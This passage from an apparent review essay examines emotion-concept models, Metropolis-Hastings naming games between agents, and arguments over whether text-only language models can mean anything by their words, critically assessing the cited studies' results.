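Barrett's theory has gaps as well. It gives emotion words a central role, but in one experiment American adults learned three emotion categories that have no English name, and labels didn't help them learn. Van Heijst and colleagues know of no study that tests the theory in infants, while newborns can apparently tell happy, sad and surprised faces apart. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) objects to the emphasis on interoception and argues that emotions are states produced by rewards and punishments, which give an animal its goals.

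Van Heijst and colleagues suggest that one camp is explaining emotion and the other feeling. The evidence favours Barrett on the narrower question of how words are learned, because the bodily signals researchers have measured do not reliably show which emotion word applies. This evidence does not establish the rest of Barrett's theory.

### Sixty pictures

In *Study of Emotion Concept Formation by Integrating Vision, Physiology, and Word Information*, Tsurumaki, Hieida and Miyazawa (2024) built a working model of Barrett's account. They showed 31 people 60 pictures from a standard collection that psychologists use to provoke emotions. Each picture appeared for six seconds while a wristband measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, and a chest sensor recorded the heartbeat. Participants then had 50 seconds to say Japanese words for how the picture made them feel, and 15 seconds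 to rate their feelings on scales including pleasantness and arousal. The researchers left out two people with large gaps in their bodily signals and trained a separate model for each of the other 29.

The model uses the layered form of multimodal LDA that Attamimi's team had used to join objects to actions. Its lower layer has one part for bodily signals, one for pictures and one for words. The upper layer combines their estimates of which categories fit the current moment, computes a prediction for each part from the other two, and passes it back down. Each part then sorts its own data again using that prediction.

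A person's heartbeat may fit two bodily categories equally well. If the picture shows a snarling dog and the person says "scary", the model's higher-level expectation can lead it to assign the heartbeat to the category that usually goes with such pictures and words. Tsurumaki and colleagues treat the resulting bodily categories as the model's emotion concepts and set their number at four, one for each combination of pleasant or unpleasant with excited or calm.

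To compare the categories with what people reported, the researchers averaged everyone's ratings and divided the pictures into the same four groups. They measured the match with the Rand index, the proportion of picture pairs on which two sortings agree, either by putting both pictures together or by keeping them apart. A random sorting would score 0.56, because most pairs belong in different groups and it would usually separate them. The models scored 0.75 on average.

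Tsurumaki and colleagues describe the full model's score of 0.75 as matching over 70% of the categories people reported. That makes the result sound better than it is, because 0.75 is a little over two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Adding pictures and words didn't raise the score, since a model with only skin conductance and heartbeat also reached 0.75. Skin conductance alone scored 0.67 and heartbeat alone scored 0.69. The two scales of core affect did appear more often in plots of the full models' categories, in 10 people compared with 4, but the researchers judged this by eye.

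A concept should also make it possible to predict missing information. The researchers retrained each model on 45 of the pictures, then gave it one kind of information about each of the other 15 and had it predict the rest. They scored the predictions with $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual ones, so lower scores are better. Their chance baseline was a guess that treats every possibility as equally likely.

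| What the model had to predict | Chance | From the body | From the picture | From the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 3.3 | – | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Heartbeat | 1.9 | – | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Picture | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.51 |
| All words | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | – |
| Emotional words only | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | – |

The models beat chance at predicting bodily signals and words, and failed completely with pictures.

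Chance is very easy to beat here. For words, it means giving equal probability to all 3,626 words in the data, most of which any one person probably never said. A program that ignored the heartbeat and always predicted the words that person used most would beat it too. The results look rather like that program's, since the models predicted words equally well from the body and from the picture, as they would if neither made much difference. The models also beat chance by the most for pleasant, calm pictures, where people kept repeating the same words. Vong and colleagues dealt with a similar worry by training a copy of their model on shuffled pairs. The same check would show how much Tsurumaki's models had learned about which heartbeats go with which words.

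The Rand index result has a better baseline, and it shows that skin conductance and heartbeat carry some information about how pleasant and exciting people find a picture. But fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in excitement, so the test can't show that a model has either concept. The result also doesn't favour Barrett's theory over basic emotion theory, because both would lead us to expect bodies to react to unpleasant pictures. Barrett holds that the situation turns core affect into an emotion, so it is disappointing that pictures and words made no difference to the score, although a test with only four groups left little room for them to improve it. The groups were also based on ratings averaged across everyone, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not evaluate how one person's concepts differ from another's, as the expert skier's would from the beginner's.

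### What multimodal models lack

Tsurumaki's models learned from recordings of people's bodies, but Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* that models should have internal states of their own. They distinguish external embodiment, which means perceiving and acting on the world, from internal embodiment, which means continuously monitoring and regulating one's own internal state. They say that work on multimodal language models has concentrated on the external kind.

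On one view, bodily signals are more than an additional modality, because the brain has to control them as well as sense them. A person can see many different colours without harm, but blood sugar and temperature must stay within narrow limits. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) describes one way this control could work: the brain predicts the state the body should be in, and reflexes change the body until it matches the prediction.

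Kadambi and colleagues have weaker evidence that models perform worse because they lack such signals. They showed several models a picture of about a dozen dots marking the joints of a human body, which people recognise at once. Gemini 2.0 called it a constellation. Later models recognised the figure when it was upright, but in October 2025 all the models they tested still failed when the picture was rotated by 20 degrees. Kadambi and colleagues connect such failures to the lack of a body, but the later models improved without one, and the researchers expect more training to help.

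The paper proposes giving models internal variables, such as energy and thermal stress, that change over time and alter what the model finds rewarding. Such a model would need connections from its later stages back to its earlier ones, and training data that includes simulated bodily signals. In one proposed test, an agent has to rest or look for food when its energy runs low, even if this interferes with its task. Another tests whether agents help each other when one agent's internal state affects another's. The paper contains no experiment with such a model, and none of the proposed tests measures what an agent's words mean.

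### Seventy units of energy

A homeostatic agent must keep internal variables within bounds. Suppose a robot's battery holds 100 units of energy and the robot works best at 70. Each step uses one unit, a charging pad adds 20, and at zero the robot stops permanently. Its designers reward any change that brings the energy closer to 70 and penalise any change that takes it further away.

If the robot reaches a pad with 30 units left, charging takes it to 50 and gives a reward of 20, but if it arrives with 70 units, charging takes it to 90 and gives a penalty of 20. The pad looks the same both times, so the robot can't tell from camera images alone whether the pad is worth using.

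Suppose people say "hungry" whenever the robot has fewer than 40 units. The robot learns to associate the word with a low reading, with pads being worth a detour, and with the prediction that it will stop within 40 steps unless it finds a pad. This fits Roy's account, in which a word expresses what will happen if the agent acts. It also connects the word to the robot's goals, a connection Müller found missing from Taddeo and Floridi's robot.

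### Does anything have to be at stake?

A second robot has the same energy gauge but runs on mains power, so nothing happens to it when the gauge reaches zero. For this robot the reading only labels a state, as skin conductance did for Tsurumaki's models. If the second robot learns from recordings of the first, it can say "hungry" at the same readings and predict just as well when the first robot will stop. Both robots would then use the word in the same way, and they could easily organise their concepts in the same way too.

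The battery reading could expand what both robots can learn. Vera's agents were close to chance at learning a word for two categories that looked very different, because they had only vision. A charging pad and a spare battery look nothing alike, but both make the gauge go up, so a robot that records the gauge can use the reading to group them under one word. This works equally well whether or not the robot's survival depends on the gauge.

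The battery robot's mistakes can matter to the robot itself, because it stops in the middle of the floor if it misjudges its charge, whereas the mains robot's mistakes matter only to the people who check its answers. But a robot can discover an error without having a stake in survival. Roy's robot could do so when its gripper closed on nothing, though its survival didn't depend on the cup. A stake in survival also isn't enough to give a system concepts. Plants must keep their water within bounds, but as Müller observed, they have goals without meanings.

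Human examples can't settle whether an agent needs some stake in its own bodily states to understand words for them. A doctor who has never had low blood sugar can use "hypoglycaemic" well, but the doctor has been hungry and ill in other ways, and may understand the word partly through those experiences. GPT-4o has had no such experiences, and its ratings of bodily words were close to people's, though rating words is only a small part of using them.

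The need to survive probably affects which words agents would invent more than whether they can learn the words people teach them. Unlike Steels's robots, whose survival didn't depend on colour, the battery robot would have good reason to distinguish "low" from "nearly empty" before anyone taught it those words. The mains robot would have no such reason. But it might have an advantage in learning taught words if each robot learned only from its own experience. A battery robot that is good at staying alive would seldom let its battery run down, so it would have few chances to learn "starving".

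## How can agents with different bodies come to share concepts?

A battery-powered robot might invent a word for "nearly empty", but the word is of little use until another robot uses it too. The second robot can't read the first one's gauge, and its own battery may behave differently. People have the same difficulty with words such as "queasy", because nobody can feel another person's nausea. Such agents can only exchange signs (labels such as the invented word) and try to make sure they mean the same thing by them.

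### Guessing games

Steels used a series of naming games to study how agents can build a shared vocabulary from very little. In an early simulation, agents developed spatial words that let them identify one another. In the later Talking Heads experiment, agents looked through cameras at coloured shapes. One agent picked a shape, found a property that set it apart from the others, and said a word for that property, inventing one if it had none. The other agent guessed which shape the word referred to. Both then found out whether the guess was right, and strengthened or weakened the link between the word and the property accordingly.

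Agents in such a game can develop a shared vocabulary without anyone planning it. They use a successful word more often, which gives other agents more chances to learn it. Taniguchi (2024) reports in *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* that the agents came to share words and meanings for simple things such as red circles and blue rectangles.

Taniguchi's main criticism is that the agents needed feedback on every guess. The psychologist Michael Tomasello had objected that children learn few of their words this way, since adults rarely ask them to guess and then tell them whether they were right. From about nine months, infants can engage in joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know it. This ability appears before their vocabulary starts to grow quickly, so joint attention is a more realistic starting point for a model than feedback.

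### Accepting a worse word one time in four

The Metropolis-Hastings naming game assumes joint attention instead of using feedback. Yoshinobu Hagiwara and colleagues introduced it for a particular model in 2019, and *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) generalized it. The name comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw random samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly.

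Two agents look at the same object, and each forms its own internal representation of it. The speaker picks a sign at random, with better odds for signs that fit its representation. The listener compares this sign with the one it currently uses for the object and decides whether to switch. Once they have gone through all the objects, the listener adjusts its categories to fit the signs it now uses, and the agents swap roles, with neither getting any feedback on whether it was right.

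The listener accepts the speaker's sign with probability

$$r=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(z_L\mid w_S)}{P(z_L\mid w_L)}\right)$$

Here $z_L$ is the listener's representation of the object, $w_S$ is the speaker's sign and $w_L$ is the listener's current sign. $P(z_L\mid w)$ measures how well a sign $w$ explains what the listener perceives. It is high if the things the listener calls $w$ usually look like this one.

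Suppose two robots are looking at an unripe lemon. The listener calls it "mo", which explains its view with a probability of 0.20. The speaker proposes "ka", which explains the listener's view with a probability of 0.05. The listener accepts "ka" with probability 0.05 / 0.20, or one time in four. If the listener had started with "ka" and the speaker had proposed "mo", the ratio would have been 4, which is capped at 1, so the listener would certainly have switched.

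It may seem odd to accept a worse word at all. But the word is worse only from where the listener stands, and the speaker may have a better view. Suppose that on the speaker's evidence "ka" has a probability of 0.6 and "mo" 0.4, and that the speaker proposes them at those rates. To combine the evidence, we multiply each of these by how well the sign explains the listener's view:

$$\text{ka: }0.6\times0.05=0.03\qquad\text{mo: }0.4\times0.20=0.08$$

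Together, then, the two robots' evidence supports "ka" with a probability of 0.03 / 0.11, or about 27%, and "mo" with 73%.

The game produces the same figures without any agent doing this multiplication. In each round, a listener that holds "mo" switches to "ka" with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and a listener that holds "ka" switches to "mo" with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Over many rounds, switches in the two directions balance when the listener holds "ka" about 27% of the time, because 0.27 × 0.40 is about the same as 0.73 × 0.15. A listener that accepted every proposal would hold "ka" 60% of the time, which reflects only the speaker's evidence.

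The same thing happens with any numbers. In the general algorithm, the chance of moving from an old sign $w$ to a new sign $w'$ depends on how probable each sign is given all the evidence, and on how often the speaker proposes each. The ratio is

$$\frac{P(w'\mid z_S)\,P(z_L\mid w')\times P(w\mid z_S)}{P(w\mid z_S)\,P(z_L\mid w)\times P(w'\mid z_S)}=\frac{P(z_L\mid w')}{P(z_L\mid w)}$$

where $z_S$ is the speaker's representation. Everything about the speaker cancels, because the speaker's evidence has already had its effect on which signs it proposes. The listener therefore needs to consult only its own perception. One agent could have a camera and the other a set of pressure sensors, and the rule would still work.

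The derivation assumes that the two agents' perceptions have nothing in common beyond what the sign captures. This is rarely quite true, since two robots looking at an unusually large lemon will both see that it is large. The derivation also describes long-run behavior and assumes that each agent updates its categories by the correct statistical procedure, which agents built from neural networks only approximate.

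### Digits seen at an angle

Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues tested the game on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. One agent saw them upright and the other saw them rotated by 45 degrees. The researchers scored each agent's categories with the adjusted Rand index, a version of the Rand index that gives 0 for a random sorting and 1 for a perfect one. They also measured how often the agents gave an image the same sign, using a statistic called kappa:

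$$\kappa=\frac{C_o-C_e}{1-C_e}$$

$C_o$ is the share of images on which the agents agree, and $C_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is therefore 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when the agents agree on every image.

Agents that played the game agreed with a kappa of 0.91, and each scored 0.78 for its categories. A program with access to both agents' representations scored only slightly higher for its categories, at 0.81. Agents that accepted every sign agreed with a kappa of 0.81, but their categories scored only 0.68 and 0.65, about the same as those of agents that never communicated. Accepting every sign therefore made the agents agree fairly well but did not make them better at telling digits apart.

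Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, made a similar comparison using images of ten scanned objects, such as an apple, from different camera angles. Agents that listened selectively again agreed with each other more than agents that accepted everything, and their signs matched the objects better. The agents had trained on all the images, so this doesn't show that their signs would work for new objects.

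### People are more accommodating

In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) tested whether people follow the rule. They put 20 people into pairs, in separate rooms, and had them name colour patches with the letters A to E. From each person's own sorting of the patches, the researchers estimated how likely the rule would be to accept each proposed name. People's acceptance rate was about 0.51 times the rule's acceptance probability plus 0.48. They therefore accepted nearly every name that the rule was almost certain to accept, but also about half of those it was almost certain to reject.

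The rule still predicted people's choices better than four alternatives, including a fixed rate of acceptance. Some of the extra acceptance may reflect politeness, and the instructions had stressed that sharing names was crucial. A bigger limitation is that the rule is meant to combine different evidence, but both people saw the same patches, so there was hardly any to combine.

In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), 69 people each played with a computer agent, and each partner saw different, partial information about the items. An agent that used the Metropolis-Hastings rule to decide which proposals to accept ended up with signs that fit the partners' combined information better than those of an agent that rejected every proposal. But there was no statistically significant difference between the selective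 agent and one that accepted every proposal. Perhaps one selective partner is enough, and the human was already selective.

### Language as one large brain

Taniguchi has built a theory of language on this game. Many neuroscientists think the brain works by predictive coding, constantly predicting sensory input and correcting its model of the world when it is wrong. The collective predictive coding hypothesis extends this idea to a community, whose members develop language because it helps them collectively predict what they perceive.

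The robot with multimodal LDA inferred a hidden category that accounted for both what it saw and what it felt. If that robot were split in two, with the camera on one half and the fingers on the other, the mathematics would stay the same, but the category would become a word that the halves exchange and that belongs to neither. The naming game would let them infer it without joining their circuits. In a community, each person acts like one of the robot's senses. Taniguchi adds that if language forms this way, text would carry a record of what people have perceived, which might explain why language models contain so much knowledge about the world.

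Taniguchi acknowledges that the hypothesis doesn't yet have enough evidence, but cites the experiment with colour patches as some support. That support is fairly weak, because people often accepted names they should have rejected. Even if they had followed the rule perfectly, the experiment would show only that pairs of people could pool evidence this way when naming things, not that languages formed because people did so.

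The theory also assumes a good deal. The 2026 account by Taniguchi and colleagues no longer has to assume a link between two agents' perceptions, because it derives the link from the fact that the same object caused both. But it still assumes that the agents are attending to the same object and that the world has a finite number of categories. Joint attention doesn't fully solve Quine's problem, since it settles which object a word is about but not which feature of that object. In the digit experiment, the researchers also supplied exactly ten signs for ten digits.

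Another difficulty is that the speaker's evidence cancels only if the speaker proposes signs honestly, at the rates its evidence supports. A salesman who calls every car "reliable" doesn't meet this condition, and a listener who followed the rule would trust him too much. People also use language to promise, threaten and joke, and it isn't obvious how prediction would explain these uses. The hypothesis mostly concerns the meanings of words, and Taniguchi says it does not explain why language emerged only in humans.

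Other research programmes have different ideas of what shared signs are for. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game*, which extends the game to more than two agents, compares them. In studies of how language passes between generations, success means that everyone uses the same sign for each object. In guessing games like Steels's, it means that the listener can pick out the object the speaker intended. In collective predictive coding, it means that the signs represent the world well. The digit experiment suggests that the first and last of these really differ, because the agents that accepted everything did well at using the same signs but represented the digits no better than solitary agents did.

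### Acted feelings and simulated bodies

Feelings can't be seen directly the way lemons and digits can. In May 2026, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues applied the game to emotions in *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*. They asked whether two agents could agree on emotion categories even if their bodies reacted differently, as Barrett's theory suggests they could.

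The researchers used recordings of 24 actors speaking in eight ways: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted and surprised. Agent A received the 12 men and Agent B the 12 women. Each recording stood for the agent's own reaction to some event, with the actor's face and voice as the agent's own. The researchers added a simulated bodily signal for core affect, made of one number for pleasantness and one for excitement. Each number $X$ changes over time according to

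$$dX_t=\theta(\mu-X_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t$$

The first term pulls the number towards a target $\mu$ at a speed set by $\theta$. The second adds random fluctuations whose size is set by $\sigma$. For a happy recording, the targets were 0.9 for pleasantness and 0.5 for excitement, and for an angry one they were −0.6 and 0.6.

Each agent used a neural network to compress face, voice and body into nine numbers, sorted the results into categories, and had nine signs to name them with. The agents either didn't communicate, accepted signs selectively by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, or accepted every sign. Agent A always had the original body. Agent B had the same body in some runs. In others, its bodily target for happiness was unpleasant and slightly sluggish, or its signal for pleasantness or excitement was only a quarter as strong. The researchers ran every combination ten times. The average kappas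 were:

| Bodily signals | No communication | Selective acceptance | Every sign accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only face and voice | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| The same in both agents | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| B's happiness reversed | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| B's pleasantness weakened | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| B's excitement weakened | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

If the agents used all nine signs equally often, a kappa of 0.51 would mean that they agreed on about 56% of recordings, and a kappa of 0.39 would mean about 46%. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues used a kappa scale on which 0.51 is "moderate" and 0.39 is only "fair", though Zhang and colleagues call 0.39 high.

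The selective agents' categories also matched the actors' intended emotions better. With the same bodies, their adjusted Rand indices were 0.41 and 0.35, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 for agents that learned alone and 0.12 for both agents that accepted everything. Communication helped the agent with weak excitement most on anger and fear, which one would expect it to find hard. It recognised 53% of angry recordings, up from 31%, and 43% of fearful ones, up from 27%. Its partner did worse on six of the eight emotions than when paired with an agent like itself. For example, it recognised 53% of neutral recordings instead of 72%.

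The most serious problem is that the researchers generated the bodily signal from the emotion label. The agents never saw the labels, but each received a noisy version of them through its simulated body. Without the bodily signal, selective agents had a kappa of 0.38 and agents that accepted everything had 0.34, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Their categories were also poor, scoring about 0.2 at best. Selective acceptance therefore had a clear advantage only when the bodily signal contained information about the label. The labels also gave the agents some help through the recordings of faces and voices, because a man and a woman acting separately are presumably reacting to "the same event" only in the sense that both are acting the same emotion.

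Giving every emotion its own bodily target is also a strange way to model Barrett's theory, because it comes close to the "fingerprints" that the theory rejects. A more faithful simulation would sometimes pair the same signal with different emotions, so the agents would have to use the situation to tell the emotions apart.

The scores without communication have a different problem, which is that an agent that learns alone numbers its categories arbitrarily. Anger might be sign 3 for one agent and sign 7 for the other, so kappa would be close to zero even if both had sorted the recordings identically. In the digit experiment, agents that never communicated had fairly good categories, with scores of 0.65 and 0.68, but a kappa of only 0.04. The rise from 0.01 to 0.51 therefore shows that communication gave the agents common labels, but not that their categories had been different before. Matching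 up the two agents' signs as well as possible before calculating kappa could have shown whether they were.

The comparison between 0.51 and 0.22 is more informative, since both pairs of agents exchanged signs. The adjusted Rand index doesn't depend on how the categories are numbered, so the improvement in categories is real, at least for agents whose bodily states carry the information needed to tell the categories apart.

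Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that differences between bodies help agents form better categories, but their results don't really support this. Agents with matching bodies also improved when they communicated, by about as much as agents with different bodies or more. The exception was when B's happiness was reversed. Agents with different bodies gained more in that case, but the extra gain was small compared with the variation between runs. A second source of evidence seems to help whether or not it comes from a different kind of body. The lower kappas with a weakened signal don't show that difference is harmful either, because an agent with a weaker signal also has less information. Reversing happiness made B's body different without weakening its signal, and agreement hardly fell.

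### Warm, cool, eat, play, sleep

Zhang's agents had bodily signals but could not act on them. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii, May 2026) describes two agents that regulate their bodies while they agree on symbols. Each agent has an energy level and a temperature, both on a scale from 0 to 5. Eating adds two units of energy, playing, warming up and cooling down each use one, and sleeping leaves energy unchanged. Both agents prefer a moderate amount of energy, but A likes to be hot and B likes to be cold. Their bodies follow the same rules, so the agents differ only in their preferences.

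The agents share 15 symbols, which start without meanings, and a table gives the probability of each action for each symbol. When it is an agent's turn to act, it works out which symbol would probably lead to the best outcome for its own body, and its partner proposes a symbol chosen in the same way. The acting agent uses a version of the Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept the proposal or keep its own symbol, then looks up the selected symbol in the table and acts. If it rejects the proposal, the partner may shift its preferences towards the states it would expect from the acting agent's symbol and away from those it would expect from the symbol it proposed.

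Over time, the two agents came to prefer the same temperature, which lay between their starting preferences. The symbols came to stand for actions. Early on, the agents kept warming up and cooling down, which used energy, so many symbols meant "eat". Once the agents agreed about temperature, they needed less food, and some of these symbols came to mean "sleep" instead.

Nomura and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of a "social reality" of emotion, Barrett's term for a community's agreement on which emotion concepts apply to bodily sensations. But both agents use the same table, so a symbol can't mean "eat" to one and "sleep" to the other. They agree on what the symbols mean from the first step, whereas Zhang's agents started with separate categories and had to reach agreement. To test the idea properly, the researchers would have to give each of Nomura's agents its own table and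 measure whether the two tables became alike.

The convergence of preferences is less surprising given that the researchers wrote a rule that shifts an agent's preferences whenever its partner rejects its symbol. They report no comparison with agents whose preferences stayed fixed or that accepted every symbol. Real bodies are also less flexible. Two people can compromise on room temperature, but neither can adapt to a body temperature of 33°C. The symbols also stand for actions such as eating and cooling down, so they are closer to instructions than to words like "fear".

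Unlike in Zhang's model, the choice of symbol matters to the agent here, because each symbol leads to an action that changes its body. A poor choice leaves the agent too hot or too hungry.

### The same sign for opposite signals

Zhang's agents mainly achieved agreement in use. The researchers also measured similarity of structure by comparing how each agent arranged the same events in its internal representations. When the agents had the same bodies, the score was 0.18 without communication, 0.22 with selective acceptance and 0.25 when they accepted everything. When the agents had only faces and voices, the score was lower with selective acceptance (0.14) than without communication (0.20). These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

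Vera's agents had also agreed on words while their representations hardly changed, but Vera had frozen their vision network. Zhang's networks kept learning while the agents talked, so freezing can't explain this result. The researchers point out that a choice among nine signs carries only about three bits of information, while each recording contains more than 25,000 numbers. A longer exchange, in which agents could describe how one feeling resembles another, might do more to change how they organise their categories.

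None of this tests whether the agents' experiences are the same, although the pair with reversed happiness comes closest. On the same happy occasion, A's signal is pleasant and B's is unpleasant, yet the pair agreed almost as well overall as agents with identical bodies. If the signals felt like anything, the two could be using one sign for opposite feelings. The game could not reveal this, because each agent checks a sign only against its own signals. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024) extends collective predictive coding to the structure of experience, meaning how experiences relate to one another rather than how each one feels.

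## Can a system trained only on text mean anything by its words?

Every agent described so far could check its words against something other than words, even if only a simulated body. A language model trained only on text can't, which puts it in much the same position as Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites, about half of researchers on language technology agreed that such a model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Leading models now also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, and accounts of meaning differ on how much this matters, if at all.

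### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with stock praise. When she writes that a bear is chasing her, and that she has a couple of sticks and needs a weapon, the octopus has no idea what she is talking about.

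Bender and Koller's argument has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what speakers use it to communicate, which concerns something outside language.
2. A system that only learns to predict text receives only the forms of expressions, such as marks on a page.
3. Forms alone do not contain enough information to work out what people use them to communicate.

If all three are true, no amount of text can teach such a system what words mean.

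The third premise is the one to test, and Bender and Koller defend it with a comparison. Suppose a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They argue that it would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, because the data don't contain what it would need. But they concede that shared code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. A learner equipped to recognise these tests would have some access to what the code does. Ordinary writing contains similar clues. Recipes describe what heat does to an egg, and people in novels explain why they wanted the window open. It is hard to judge how much a learner could recover from these clues without building one.

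In 2019 Bender and Koller sent the message about the bear to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. These models were trained on the writing of millions of people, while the octopus had overheard only two. But Bender and Koller had said that the quantity of text makes no difference, so their argument has been a poor prediction of behaviour.

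They could still say that the better answers mean nothing to the model. They treat translation similarly. They grant that if programs learned to translate well without ever seeing matched sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. If they can treat any success this way, their argument depends on the definition of meaning they started with rather than on what models can do.

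### How many words need a direct link?

Harnad never thought that every word needs its own link to the world, since "zebra" can get its meaning from "horse" and "stripes". His group has measured how far this could go in real dictionaries. A dictionary of six words shows the method:

| Word | Definition | Another word in the same position | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | not cold | wet | not dry |
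| cold | not hot | dry | not wet |
| light | not dark | icy | not warm |
| dark | not light | warm | not icy |
| fire | hot and light | snow | wet and icy |
| ember | dark fire | slush | warm snow |

We can leave aside "not" and "and" in the two columns on the left, because the researchers exclude words whose role is mainly grammatical. No definition uses "ember", so we can remove it and still define the other words. No remaining definition then uses "fire", so we can remove that too. The remaining four words, which the researchers call the kernel, define one another and everything else. But a person who already knows "hot" and "light" can work out "cold" and "dark", then "fire", then "ember". Two words are therefore enough to ground all six, and "cold" and "dark" would have worked equally well.

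*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) found that the kernel of a full-sized dictionary is about 10% of its words. The smallest set of words that could ground all the others is about 15% of the kernel, or roughly 1% of the dictionary, and a dictionary has a huge number of such sets. People use kernel words more often than other words and learn them younger. An earlier study by the same group, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), also put the kernel at 10% but found that the smallest grounding sets were about half of it, which would be 5% of the dictionary. Harnad's blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023) puts the smallest grounding set at around 1,000 words.

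These figures describe dictionary definitions, and a person may need more than they suggest. The method is based only on which words appear in which definitions, so it doesn't guarantee that the thousand words name things anyone could see or handle. Dictionary definitions are also rough, and one such as "dark fire" wouldn't be enough for someone to recognise an ember.

Harnad replies that the problem with definitions is that they are circular, not that they are approximate. On his account, a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it names, and indirectly grounded for someone who can define it in words that are already grounded. Indirect grounding therefore depends on some words being grounded directly. A text-only model can't recognise or handle anything, so it can't ground the first thousand words directly or any others indirectly. Its words mean something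 to its readers, whose own words are grounded, but nothing to the model. Harnad uses the same account to explain how people born blind can learn about colour from others, since they have plenty of direct experience of other things.

The two right-hand columns of the table show what is correct about this. "Wet", "dry", "icy", "warm", "snow" and "slush" have exactly the same relations to one another as the first six words, so a learner who knew only the relations couldn't tell whether the dictionary was about fire or slush. But a library contains far more relations than six definitions do, so far fewer readings would fit it, and perhaps only the right one would fit closely. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a match is not enough by itself to make a model's internal states about the world, but that text-based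 models may still represent the world.

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says he is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do, and suggests that language on that scale contains helpful constraints that nobody had expected. He thus concedes a lot about what text can teach, but still denies that ChatGPT understands anything.

The dictionary studies also make grounding look more achievable for a machine than Harnad allows. If a thousand words are enough, a robot that could recognise and handle what those words name should be able to learn the rest from definitions. Harnad asks for a robot that people couldn't tell from a human being over a lifetime. The dictionary studies don't support so high a standard, though there may be good reasons for it elsewhere.

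### Does meaning need reference?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people understood both expressions long before they knew this. "Unicorn" has a meaning even though it refers to nothing. They think a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. Someone understands "prime number" by knowing how it relates to division and to the number one, and a text can teach that. If they are right, researchers can't tell whether a model has meanings just by knowing that it was trained on text, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

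The examples show that two expressions can refer to the same thing but differ in meaning, and that an occasional word can have meaning without a referent. They don't show that words could mean anything in a system where none of them referred to anything. "Unicorn" has no referent, but it gets its meaning from words that do, such as "horse" and "horn".

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the related point that many networks of concepts are coherent, and something has to make one of them apply to our world, as the fire and slush dictionaries illustrate. They accept that conceptual role may be all there is to the meaning of "and" or "or", which don't name things. Piantadosi and Hill's theory is therefore strongest for logic and mathematics, and weakest for words that name things, such as "lemon".

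Floridi and colleagues object that human conceptual roles depend on the senses and on social life, so a model that copied those roles would only imitate meaning. But the way people born blind reason about colour suggests that a person can learn much of a concept's role without the matching sensory experience, at least when they have other senses to rely on.

### Talking about Peano

Most people who have heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can ask who he was despite knowing almost nothing about him. Externalists about reference explain this by the history of the name. People who knew Peano used it for him, others picked it up from them, and the chain of use reaches the person asking. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), apply this explanation to language models. The name has the same history in the text a model learns from, so when the model writes "Peano",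 the word refers to Peano, even though the model had no contact with him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that history isn't enough for meaning without the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about it, but what she said still seems false, which suggests that her intention fixed what "bat" meant. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose theory many externalists build on, also required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that language models have no such intentions and conclude that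 the models' outputs are literally meaningless, though readers can still learn true things from them.

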